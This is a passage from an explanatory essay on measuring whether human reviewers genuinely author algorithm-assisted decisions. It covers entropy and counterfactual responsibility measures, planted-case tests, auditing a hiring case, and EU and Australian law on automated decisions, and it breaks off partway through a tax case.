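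Time per case is useful mainly when it is very short. If nobody can read a file in under two minutes and Paul approves one in ten seconds, he hasn't read it. Long times are harder to interpret, since he may have been on the phone. Differences in effort may also leave the results unchanged. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received a bare recommendation, but the groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy. People can also decide quickly because they have few options. In the drone experiment, Faas and colleagues found that people with only one available action decided faster than everyone else, so their speed isn't a measure of how careful they were.

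These records do help to show when a person's approval is only a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that the system is then more autonomous in practice than it is under the firm's stated policy. If staff approve every file in ten seconds, the firm has delegated the decision to the system, even if its written policy is that a recruiter decides.

### The uncertainty that the machine leaves

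Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, wanted a measure of how much a person adds to what the machine has already determined. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, built one from *entropy*, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a foregone conclusion has 0. For a yes-or-no outcome in which "yes" has probability p, the entropy is

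H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Let Y be the machine's output and Z the final decision. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision for someone who knows nothing about the case, and H(Z|Y) is what remains once they know what the machine recommended. The person's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

This simple version applies when the machine only classifies cases and a person makes the final decision. The general version accounts for everything the machine has sensed, inferred and selected. A score of 0 means the machine's output completely determines the decision, and a score of 1 means the decision is independent of that output.

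Suppose the machine says "advance" half the time and the recruiter reverses 10 per cent of its outputs at random. Half the applicants still advance, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, there is a 90 per cent chance that she followed it, and the remaining uncertainty is

H(Z|Y) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47.

Her score is therefore about 0.47, although she has judged nothing. She would score 1 if she tossed a coin for every applicant. She would score 0 if she reversed every recommendation, because anyone who knew the machine's output could still predict her decision perfectly.

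A recruiter who reads each file carefully, thinks it over and always agrees with the software scores 0, as does one who approves everything unread. Irene and Paul, with six overrides each, both score about 0.33 if the software recommends "advance" half the time and their overrides go equally in each direction. The score measures a person's influence on the outcome, not her moral judgement, and Douer and Meyer say so by calling it *causal* responsibility. They claim that a person's involvement can't be meaningful if she has no causal responsibility. That claim is too strong for authorship, because the recruiter who thinks each file over and always agrees is a counterexample.

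The model also assumes that any uncertainty the machine leaves comes from the person's own information and choices, but in an office some of it comes from tiredness and misplaced clicks. And it assumes that the process is stable, so a firm that changed its hiring policy in June shouldn't compute one score for the whole year.

A person's score depends heavily on which cases the firm includes. In the original hiring case, 400 people applied and the recruiter saw 50 files. Suppose she advanced ten of them, ignoring their order in the ranking. Her score would be 1 over those 50 files but about 0.54 over all 400, because the software's cut-off had already rejected the other 350 applicants. Both figures are correct, but publishing only the first would hide the effect of the cut-off.

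People can also score too high. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment in which 60 students played factory inspectors. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a system showed a red or green signal. Students with a hard version of the task and an accurate system should have scored 12 per cent, by leaving nearly everything to the system. They actually scored 46 per cent, and they told good items from bad less well than the system did alone, so they would have done better by copying the signal. The formula for the score printed in the 2019 paper is wrong, because it subtracts the entropy of the person's decision where it should subtract that of the machine's output. The expanded formula in the 2018 paper is correct.

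In the model, the ideal user's score depends partly on values. When a person and a machine's designers weigh the two kinds of mistake similarly, and the machine is three times as good as the person at telling cases apart, the score is under 10 per cent. If they weigh the mistakes very differently, it rises to between 40 and 50 per cent, because the machine's advice no longer suits what the person cares about. A rising score might therefore mean either that recruiters have begun to disagree with the software's standards or that they have stopped paying attention, and only the files could show which.

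### The decisive vote

Entropy describes a long run of decisions, but an applicant who complains wants to know about one. For a single decision, Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a person's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for that person's act to become decisive. If the act wasn't a cause of the outcome, the degree is 0.

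Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, no single voter could have changed the result. But if five of the others had switched, the vote would have been 6 to 5, and any of the remaining six could have overturned it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the winner gets only six votes, k is 0 for each of those six voters, and their degree is 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

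These numbers aren't shares, because they don't add up to 1. Their sum is 6 in a 6 to 5 vote and nearly 2 in an 11 to 0 vote. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) cautions that the degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability, although it lies between 0 and 1. A firm that divided compensation among its staff by degree of responsibility would be misusing the measure.

A recruiter with a working override button could have changed any decision by herself, so k is always 0 and her degree of responsibility is always 1. If she approves everything unread, she gets the highest possible degree and the lowest possible entropy score. The degree correctly reflects that she could have changed the outcome, and the entropy score correctly reflects that she never did.

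A person's degree of responsibility can be very different from their authorship, as in the dismissal of Victor, the employee accused of claiming false hours. Joan thought he was innocent, but her answer to the hypothetical question about dismissal was decisive, so her degree of responsibility is 1, the same as that of Leila, who wanted him dismissed. Chockler and Halpern say that their definition deliberately leaves out intentions and the alternatives open to a person, and that moral questions seem to need both.

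Chockler and Halpern also define a measure that accounts for what people knew. A person's *degree of blame* is her degree of responsibility averaged over the situations she thought possible before she acted. Imagine a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who had the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A recruiter who had no idea that the software marks down carers would have a degree of blame of 0 for treating them unfairly. Chockler and Halpern note that a lawyer might instead calculate the degree of blame from what the person *should* have known. That is the better choice for a firm, because otherwise its staff could lower their blame by not reading the vendor's documentation.

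Douer and Meyer object that this approach assesses a known set of past acts, whereas a designer needs to know how much people will contribute on average. That is a fair reason to have both measures, with the assessment of past acts used to review a complaint and the expected average used to monitor a department.

### Judging before and after seeing the advice

Case records can't show what a recruiter would have decided alone, but a simple test can, at least in part. On a sample of files, she records her own decision, then sees the software's recommendation and makes a final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, reports that this two-stage design has become standard in recent studies, because researchers can't detect a change of mind without the first decision.

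The *switching rate* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the machine's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it alongside the agreement rate, the share of all final decisions that match the machine's. Suppose the firm tests both recruiters on 100 files each.

| | Irene | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Initial disagreements with the software | 8 | 30 |
| Disagreements abandoned | 2 | 24 |
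| Switching rate | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Final overrides | 6 | 6 |

Their final records are still identical, with 94 agreements and six overrides each. But 24 of Paul's agreements began as disagreements, compared with two of Irene's.

Paul's rate is high compared with those in published research. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Together, these figures give a switching rate of about 0.29.

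Still, a switching rate of 0.8 isn't evidence of a fault until we know in which disagreements Paul switched to the software's answer. Suppose the software was right in 20 of the 30 and wrong in ten. If he switched in all 20 cases where it was right and only four where it was wrong, he was learning from it selectively. If he switched in 16 of the 20 and eight of the ten, his rate would still be 0.8, but he switched just as often when it was wrong as when it was right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore reports two rates: *over-reliance*, the share of cases with a wrong AI answer in which people switch to it, and *under-reliance*, the share of cases with a right AI answer in which they don't. In the lie-detection experiment of *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people who didn't know how good their AI adviser was switched about equally often whether it was good, middling or poor.

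Splitting the rate like this requires a right answer. There is one for skin cancer, but perhaps not for how much hardship should count in an applicant's favour. Paul may have switched because the software's explanation included a consideration he had missed, or he may have simply deferred to the software. If he changed his mind for a good reason, he has lost none of his authorship. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people switched more when several AI advisers agreed, but there too the rate alone can't show whether people were persuaded or just conformed.

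Irene's low rate is open to doubt for a different reason. She agreed with the software on 92 files before seeing its answer. She may share the firm's idea of a good applicant, or, after three years of using the software, she may have learned its pattern of recommendations so well that she no longer needs to see them. The test can't detect this earlier influence because it only measures changes between her first answer and her second.

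It may also understate what happens on an ordinary day. Berger and colleagues found that people strongly tend to stick with their initial judgement, but Paul doesn't have to form one on most files.

### Planted cases

In a planted case, the tester knows the recommendation is wrong and checks whether the reviewer objects. To test moral judgement, the recommendation should misapply one of the organisation's stated values. Suppose the firm has now adopted a written rule that time spent caring for a relative must not count against an applicant. The tester prepares 100 files. In 80, the recommendation follows the rule, and in 20 it rejects a good applicant because of years spent as a carer. The applicants should be invented, or the system should block the decision before it takes effect, a precaution that *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also recommends.

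Counting the planted cases that a recruiter catches isn't enough, because someone who objected to everything would catch them all. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal among noise, solves this by using two rates. The hit rate (H in this context, unrelated to entropy) is the share of planted cases in which she objects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound ones in which she objects. Benk and Miller give the two standard formulas:

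d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Here Z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.8) is 0.84 and Z(0.1) is −1.28. *Sensitivity*, d′, shows how well she tells bad recommendations from good ones. The *criterion*, c, shows how much it takes to make her object, and a high value means that she is reluctant. (The formulas break down at rates of exactly 0 or 1, so analysts usually adjust such counts slightly.)

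| | Objected to planted cases | Objected to sound cases | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Irene | 4 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 0.80 | 1.24 |
| A colleague who distrusts the software | 16 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 0 | −0.84 |

The colleague catches as many planted cases as Paul, but only because he objects to four recommendations in five regardless of what they contain. Paul looked much the weaker of the two in the switching test, but he is good at noticing when the software breaks the firm's rule, though he seems to give way on other matters. Irene lets most violations through. With only 20 planted cases these figures are rough (Paul's true hit rate could be from about 58 to 92 per cent), but the gap between him and Irene is too large to be explained by chance.

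Irene's criterion may be high because her manager punishes overrides, so she sees problems but keeps quiet. The firm can repeat the test with a promise that objections will have no consequences. If she then objects more often to planted and sound cases alike, so that c falls and d′ stays the same, her manager was at least part of the reason for her silence. It also helps to ask her separately whether she agrees with the recommendation and what she would decide. *EduPanel* (2026) showed experts an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of them deliberately wrong. The experts agreed much less with the wrong ratings, but they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21 per cent) as when it was right (17 per cent).

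Those experts detected larger planted errors more often: 29 per cent of errors of two points, 41 per cent of three points and 55 per cent of four. A test that plants only flagrant violations will therefore overstate people's vigilance.

A person's criterion can shift without a detectable change in accuracy. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people working unaided, but neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to their criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible, but their participants were lay people, so this still needs to be tested. If hiring works the same way, a recruiter may reject people on less evidence when software recommends rejection, and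 measuring her accuracy would not detect the change.

Planted cases can show whether a person applies the stated values, but not whether she has made them her own. A recruiter who enforces the carers' rule perfectly may never have thought about it, and one who ignores it may have thought hard and concluded that it is mistaken. Trying to design the test can still show a firm where it hasn't stated its values. The firm in the original hiring case couldn't have planted a file about carers, because it had no stated view for a recommendation to misapply.

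### Changing the facts behind a reason

Moral authorship also requires being ready to give and defend reasons, so a firm might ask for them. Faas and colleagues asked participants to explain each decision, and took the answers as a sign that people had stayed engaged and weren't choosing at random. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a reason for agreeing with a machine as well as for disagreeing, which removes one incentive to agree.

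But people can find reasons for almost anything, so the firm also has to check whether a stated reason affected the decision. It can do this by changing the fact that the reason cites. Suppose Irene rejects an applicant who spent four years caring for her father, and writes that the applicant's skills must be out of date. Some weeks later, the tester gives her a similar file with a different name, in which the applicant completed a demanding refresher course last month. If outdated skills were the real reason, Irene should now advance the applicant or at least hesitate.

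The tester should also change things the reason did not cite, above all the software's recommendation. Because nobody is perfectly consistent, the tester should also repeat some files with no relevant change. Suppose the firm does each of these with 20 of Irene's files and 20 of Paul's.

| What the tester changed | Irene's decisions that changed | Paul's decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
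| The fact cited in the reason | 3 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| The software's recommendation | 2 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Paul's reasons have some effect on what he decides, but the recommendation has more. That isn't necessarily a fault, but he can't honestly leave the recommendation out when he gives his reasons. He could say that he treats the software as evidence, but he would then have to defend trusting it.

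Neither Irene's stated reasons nor the software makes much difference to her decisions, so something else in the files must be influencing her. If she advances most of the applicants once the tester replaces their years of caring with years of military service, the firm has found that influence. Her rejections are attributable to her because they express a dislike of career gaps for caring that she brings to the files, wherever she picked it up. But she has never defended that dislike and may not know she has it.

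A decision that stays the same doesn't always discredit the reason. Irene might have rejected someone for both outdated skills and a careless covering letter, when either would have been enough. The tester can allow for this by asking her to list all her reasons and changing them together, or by having her rate applicants from 0 to 100, so that smaller effects show up. The method also works for people who explain themselves badly. Howell's example, Ursula, reliably does right without being able to say why. Her decisions would still change when the morally important facts did.

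### How staff could game the measures

All of these measures are easier to trust if nobody's pay depends on them.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | How staff could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Staff who never depart from a machine known to err | Whether agreement was considered | Reverse a few borderline cases each week |
| Time per case | Decisions too fast for anyone to have read the file | What the person did with the time | Leave files open |
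| Entropy score | Influence over a run of cases | Considered agreement; a cut-off applied earlier | Decide some cases at random |
| Degree of responsibility | Whether one person could have changed one outcome | Intentions and actual thought | Add a second approver, so that nobody is decisive alone |
| Switching rate | Judgements given up on seeing the advice | Standards absorbed earlier; whether the switch was justified | Guess the software's answer and enter it first |
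| Planted cases | Failure to notice or object to breaches of stated values | Whether the person accepts those values | Warn colleagues; object to every file that resembles a test |
| Changed facts | Reasons that had no effect on the decision | Cases with several sufficient reasons | Give reasons too vague to test, such as "overall fit" |

Some of these tricks can be detected. A recruiter who enters the software's likely answer first will have very few initial disagreements, but she will also tend to let planted cases through. A high proportion of reasons like "overall fit" is also worth reporting, since they commit the recruiter to nothing. Adding a second approver can lower each person's degree of responsibility without either of them thinking any less. If either approver can reject an applicant alone and both do, k is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2. The degree stays at 1 if rejection requires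 both of them, because each could still have prevented it.

The firm can game the measures too, by reporting the entropy score for 50 files instead of 400 or by planting only obvious errors. It may also be unwilling to pay to fix the problems the tests find. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, notes that people have evaluated oversight mechanisms mostly under simulated conditions, and that how well the mechanisms work depends partly on whether an institution will accept the burden of an override.

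Gaming can also hurt applicants. Suppose the firm announces that it expects more overrides, and Paul responds by reversing ten more recommendations, chosen at random from those he would have followed. Ten applicants then get the opposite of the decision he thought they should get. His override rate rises from 6 to 16 per cent and his entropy score from about 0.33 to 0.63, so on a dashboard he looks like the most independent recruiter in the department.

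## How can an organisation trace who settled the values in a decision?

Tests of Irene and Paul can show how each treats a file, but not who chose the software's target variable or who decided that a recruiter should read only 50 of 400 applications. *Is Strategic Decision-Making Still Human?* (Okeke and Abel, 2026) is an unreviewed survey of 62 works on how firms use algorithms in strategy. It locates power in the earlier filtering of options as well as in the final choice. To find out who had that power over the carer, the firm has to audit the whole process, from the choice of a goal to the letter that told her the result.

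Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) provide a basis for such an audit in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. They borrow from English administrative law, which treats a decision as a process that begins before anyone decides and extends to the consequences. They want organisations to keep records at every stage, including when they commission a system, choose its training data, test it, use it on individuals and investigate complaints. They think research has focused too much on explaining models, because problems often start elsewhere, for instance in what people use a model for.

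### Five questions about each judgement

The auditor first lists the points at which somebody chose between values or should have done. Walton's five points, from ends to final form, are a good checklist, though a real process usually contains several choices under each. The auditor then asks the same questions about every choice:

1. Who settled it?
2. What authority did that person have to settle it?
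3. What reasons did anyone record at the time?
4. Which alternatives did they consider?
5. Can anyone reopen it in a particular case?

An organisation needs to ask separately who had authority, because people can make value judgements without it. Suppose an analyst at the firm quietly halves the weight of career gaps because she thinks the ranking is unfair to carers. She is the moral author of the new weight, although nobody gave her the right to set it, and the firm has to adopt her decision or reverse it. Conversely, a director with full authority may sign off a decision without thinking about it.

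The question about alternatives is the most revealing, because people who saw that they had a choice can usually name an option they rejected. Someone who says "We chose appraisal ratings over length of stay, although some managers mark harshly" has probably discussed the options, while someone who says "We chose appraisal ratings because they are objective" could be repeating a brochure.

The list of choices could be endless, so it helps to work backwards from one applicant. The auditor changes one thing at a time and checks whether the carer would have got further. If she would have ranked 38th without the career gap, the weight given to the gap made the difference, and somebody should have judged that weight. She ranked 212th, so reading the top 100 files wouldn't have helped her, but reading the top 250 would have. If correcting a spelling mistake in her form moves her only to 209th,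 the auditor can ignore how the software treats spelling, at least in her case. Some choices belong on the list even though they didn't affect the result, such as what the firm told her afterwards.

### Where the evidence is

Procurement files show what the firm was trying to buy. If the bid comparison sheet has columns for price, speed and security but none for the target, meaning what each product predicts, the buyers probably never compared targets. The vendor's model documentation should identify the target, the training data and the default settings, but it seldom records why this client accepted them. Meeting minutes may show who raised an objection. If they don't mention career gaps, either nobody discussed the subject or the minutes are incomplete.

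Interviews can help establish who decided, if anyone did. The auditor should ask people separately, before showing them any documents, who decided that a career gap should lower an applicant's score. If the recruiter names the manager, the manager names the vendor, and the vendor points to the firm's own data, the auditor has good reason to suspect that nobody decided. Appeal records show whether the power to reopen a decision exists in practice. If sixty rejected applicants have asked for a review and nobody has reread a single file, the answer to the fifth question is no, even if the written policy provides for reviews.

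Cobbe and colleagues describe *unwitting opacity*, in which people fail to record something because they don't realise that it will matter. The problem is especially serious here because the documents won't include choices that nobody noticed. An auditor therefore has to list the choices by examining the process itself, and to look for missing decisions as well as bad ones.

An organisation can do much of this work before it starts using a system. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) describe an assessment of an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to introduce. Working with an external auditor, they used interviews and participatory design to map how information would move between the software and the municipality's staff, then analysed which questions people in different roles could get answered. They call a question answerable if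 the process contains the information that would settle it. This differs from a person's duty to give reasons.

How much the carer's four years lowered her score is hidden in the vendor's model, but the reason for lowering it may be missing altogether. If nobody ever judged that those years should lower her score, no document or explanation tool can supply a reason. The municipal study is evidence that auditors can map such questions in a real organisation, though the people interviewed may have described the process incorrectly.

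### An audit of the hiring case

The audit below is an invented example. The carer complains in May, a month after her rejection, and the firm's internal auditor traces eight choices.

| Choice | Who settled it, and with what authority | Recorded reasons and alternatives | Main evidence | Could anyone reopen it for the carer? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank applicants by software | The director, within her budget | Saves 58 hours of reading per vacancy; she considered a second recruiter | Procurement file | Yes, by reading her file | Authored by the director |
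| Define a "high performer" as someone with top appraisal ratings | The vendor's product team, for all its clients | Every client has appraisals; the team rejected sales figures and length of stay | Model documentation; vendor interview; contract | No | Authored by the vendor, blamed on the firm |
| Accept that definition for this job | Nobody; a project manager left the default in place | None | Minutes; interviews | No procedure exists | Authored by nobody |
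| Count a career gap against an applicant | Nobody; the model derived the penalty from old appraisals | None | Vendor's tests; interviews | No; the recruiter can't change the weights | Authored by nobody |
| Read only the top fifty files | The manager, who is in charge of the vacancy | One day was available; he considered reading 100 | Email to the recruiter; system log | Yes, by the manager | Authored by the manager, blamed on the recruiter |
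| Choose among the fifty | The recruiter, under her job description | Notes comparing the applicants | Case notes; interview | Only if her file is added | Authored by the recruiter |
| Tell unread applicants that they had received "careful consideration" | Nobody; an officer approved the wording for people the firm had interviewed, and the software sent it to everyone | None for unread applicants | History of the letter template | Yes, with a corrected letter | Authored by nobody |
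| Limit appeals to factual errors | The head of human resources, under staffing policy | Cost; she rejected a full rereading | Policy paper; appeal records | Yes, as an exception | Authored by the head of human resources |

Even when an organisation can identify who settled the values in a decision, that person may still have chosen badly. The head of human resources thought about appeals and chose to let applicants correct facts but not challenge standards. The facts recorded about the carer are correct, so her appeal will fail. But she now knows whose decision to dispute, and the head of human resources can be asked to defend it.

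The second kind of finding, in which one party authored a choice and another gets the blame, often comes from how systems keep records. The manager set the limit of fifty, but the recruiter clicked the button that closed the vacancy, so her login appears beside all 350 unread applications. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can mislead people about where a problem lies. This can happen without anyone intending it. When someone does intend it, it is agency laundering, and the choice of words can help. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, point to a possible incentive to convince the public that AI models are "agentic", since this can shift blame from companies and developers to the model. If the firm tells the carer that "our AI agent" made the decision, the auditor should check that claim like any other.

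The vendor's contract describes the definition of a "high performer" as "client-selected", but the firm only left a default unchanged, so the vendor is the definition's author. The firm is still accountable for not judging whether the definition suited this job, because only the firm could have done so. An auditor who treated writing the definition and accepting it as one choice would name the vendor as author and miss the firm's failure. A choice is therefore worth splitting whenever two parties could have decided it differently.

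"Authored by nobody" is the hardest finding to establish, because the person who settled the values may have left the firm. The auditor should list the files she searched and the people she interviewed, so that a former employee can correct her.

### Published frameworks

An auditor could also start from a published framework. The simplest is the co-agency framework, published in the journal *AI and Ethics* and explained by its author in *From Fear to Framework*. It covers four dimensions: *initiative* (who sets a process in motion), *decision scope* (what kinds of decision people delegate and how much depends on those decisions), *oversight* (who can review or intervene), and *responsibility attribution* (who remains answerable when somebody contests the outcome). *Behind the Paper*, by the same author, argues that accountability can erode while people are still present, because their roles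 become blurred.

The hiring firm could easily answer all four questions. The manager starts the ranking, the software screens 400 people, the recruiter may override it, and the firm answers for the result. These answers would not reveal that nobody had judged the career gap. The question about initiative is more useful for AI agents, such as the one that began messaging applicants at 9 p.m., because it would lead the auditor to ask whose idea that was.

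Alibašić (2026), in *Toward a Standards Framework for Hybrid Intelligence Governance*, proposes much more detailed standards for decisions that people and AI produce together. Each decision would leave a trace with five fields: the AI's output, the person's interpretation of it, the decision, the reasons for any departure from the AI's recommendation, and the chain of authorisation. Organisations would also decide in advance which kinds of decision belong mainly to people, and Alibašić includes "value-laden" decisions among these. Staff would have to document the AI's recommendation whether or not they follow it.

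The trace would have exposed the log's mistake about the recruiter if the firm had filled in a trace for the 350 unread applicants. But the trace begins with the AI's output, and by then the vendor has already defined a "high performer". Alibašić also suggests that decisions could be left mainly to the machine, with only periodic human audits, when its output has a calibrated confidence of at least 0.85. In hiring, that rule would conflict with the one about value-laden decisions. Even if a system is right 90 per cent of the time about who will get top appraisal ratings, the firm still has to decide whether those ratings are what it should look for.

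Enstroem (2026), in *The hollowing of the manager*, focuses on the person an audit might name. His typology places managers in four roles, according to how far algorithms mediate their work and how far they can express their own character in it. He uses the term *bounded agency* for the limits that algorithms and institutional procedures put on managers' discretion. The concept could help an auditor explain why someone with formal authority made no judgement. For example, a recruiter whose manager punishes overrides has less room to act on her values than her job description suggests.

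*Narrative responsibility* starts from the story an organisation tells about a decision. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* recommends that leaders map what happened beyond the obvious causes, distribute ownership instead of blame, and make reflection routine. Its main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver. The official investigation had documented design decisions, safety culture and gaps in regulation, but these received little attention afterwards.

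The theory behind the article comes from de Vaujany, Leclercq-Vandelannoitte and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Responsibility in the Digital Age*. They draw on the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who described imputation as attributing an action to its "true author", and extend the idea to include taking responsibility for what happens next. They also want people to revisit what did not happen, such as a missed decision. Of the four approaches, this one is the most likely to lead an auditor to the undecided question about carers.

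| Framework | What an auditor would ask | What it could miss in the hiring case | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-agency | Who starts, delegates, oversees and answers? | That nobody judged the standard | None reported; the author calls the sector examples illustrative |
| Hybrid decision standards | What did the AI and each person contribute to this decision? | Choices made before the AI's output | None; Alibašić outlines a pilot in a city government |
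| Managers' roles | How much room did the manager have to act on her own character? | Choices by the vendor | None reported; the paper is theoretical |
| Narrative responsibility | How did this come about, and what did people fail to do? | Who decided, if everyone shares the story | Illustrative cases only |

So there is no evidence that any of the four helps an organisation identify the right author. Alibašić's pilot would last a little over a year and measure how completely staff filled in the records, whether they found the system usable, and whether budgets became fairer between neighbourhoods. Even a successful pilot would not show whether the records named the people who had actually decided.

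Researchers have done more practical work on neighbouring questions. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) presents CoTrace, a method for tracing how people and AI shape the goals and requirements of joint work. It reports three studies and finds that a model's greater influence on the goals doesn't necessarily improve the result. If the manager had drafted the job criteria with a chatbot, such a method might show that the chatbot first suggested "continuous employment". The auditor would still have to ask whether the manager had considered the suggestion, since people can adopt a value they did not originate.

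Researchers could test the audit directly, and fairly easily, by simulating a firm in which they knew who had settled each choice and checking whether auditors identified the right source. In a real firm, two auditors could at least work separately and compare their findings. Suppose they agree on six of the eight choices, and each reaches the three findings as often as they appear in the table (three, two and three times). They would agree by chance about 34 per cent of the time, because (3/8)² + (2/8)² + (3/8)² = 0.34. Their agreement beyond chance is (0.75 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but both auditors could have made the same mistakes by relying on the same misleading log.

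### Reasons written after the event

Suppose the carer complains in May, and the director then writes a memo saying that the firm considered career gaps and found them relevant, and backdates it to February. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes append-only records, where staff can add entries but can't alter existing ones. Such records would show that she added the memo in May, though they couldn't show whether a memo she really wrote in February was sincere.

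Honest people also supply reasons afterwards. De Vaujany and colleagues argue that people asked to explain an action can't inspect their reasons as they might inspect the rules in a computer program, and instead construct a story that makes sense of what they did. If this is right, an interview in May is weak evidence of what the director thought in February, however truthful she is.

The auditor can look for signs that a judgement had consequences. If the firm had really concluded in February that career gaps predict poor work, somebody would probably have told the recruiter, and somebody might have objected. A record that includes an objection or a change of mind is more convincing than one in which every consideration favours the chosen option.

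A late judgement is still worth making. If the director now examines the question properly and decides that caring should not count against applicants, the standard has an author from that day. The April rejection has no author unless the firm reopens it.

### Vendor secrecy and paperwork

Vendors may refuse to explain their products. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected as intellectual property. Such a refusal would prevent the auditor from learning why the vendor chose appraisal ratings. It would also be evidence about the firm, because if the vendor never told the firm what the software predicts, nobody there can have judged whether that was a suitable thing to predict, unless they worked it out by testing the product.

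An organisation can trace more when the vendor cooperates. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes how Wilson and colleagues audited pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates. The company's staff introduced the auditors to the system and helped them with the code, and pymetrics passed, subject to stated qualifications. The paper treats the audit as a good example of accountability but notes that it left out the stage of debate and discussion. This omission is serious for tracing authorship, because during debate somebody could ask the company to defend its idea of a good candidate.

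Audits can also reward people for filling in forms. Alibašić proposes that at least 90 per cent of decision traces should be complete. A firm with 400 applicants could meet that target with forty incomplete traces, and the carer's could be one of them. At five minutes each, completing all 400 would take over 33 hours, and staff would be tempted to let a language model fill in the field meant for human interpretation. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information can hide what matters as effectively as too little. The firm would probably learn more from tracing ten applications backwards in detail than from 400 completed forms.

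Penalties have a similar effect. If a manager loses part of her bonus whenever the auditor finds that nobody decided something, she will make sure every box contains a name. The airline review panels described in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East try to avoid this by looking for lessons instead of culprits. According to the same article, shared stories can obscure accountability when leaders control them. One safeguard is to show the carer the draft findings and let her reply. Even if she doesn't know how the model works, she can ask why a letter about "careful consideration" went to someone whose file nobody had opened.

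## When does the law count a decision as a human's?

The carer could take her complaint to a court or a regulator instead of the firm's auditor. Judges and legislators usually ask whether a person made a decision rather than who settled the values in it, because the answer can determine whether the decision was lawful, whether it binds the organisation and what the person affected may demand. Their answers are practical theories of authorship, and they differ a good deal. Some laws require only that somebody could have changed the result, while others require that somebody considered the case or gave reasons.

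### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the example of online recruitment "without any human intervention". An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

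In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court (the CJEU) made it harder for an employer to avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every result. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the decisions.

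The judges held that producing the score was itself a decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also wanted to close a gap, because if only the bank's refusal counted, OQ could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank generally didn't have the information to give her one. Under this ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position may not produce such scores unless one of the exceptions applies.

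A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the CJEU took the crucial fact, that the banks relied heavily on the score, from the referring court's description. An employer therefore can't learn from the judgment how much reliance is too much. If the hiring firm were in the EU, the 350 applicants whose files nobody opened would have a strong argument that the ranking was the decision. The firm could reply that a human manager chose to stop at fifty, but he didn't choose which applicants fell below that cutoff.

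The fifty whose files the recruiter read are in a weaker position, unless she nearly always follows the ranking.

### Does a decision need a mental process?

Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, owed the tax office $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer, Mr Celantano, typed details into a computer template and had the resulting letter sent without reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of $839,115.43, about $318,000 less than the total, and stated that this included interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The office later told him that it had sent the letter in error, and it eventually cancelled only a small part of the interest.

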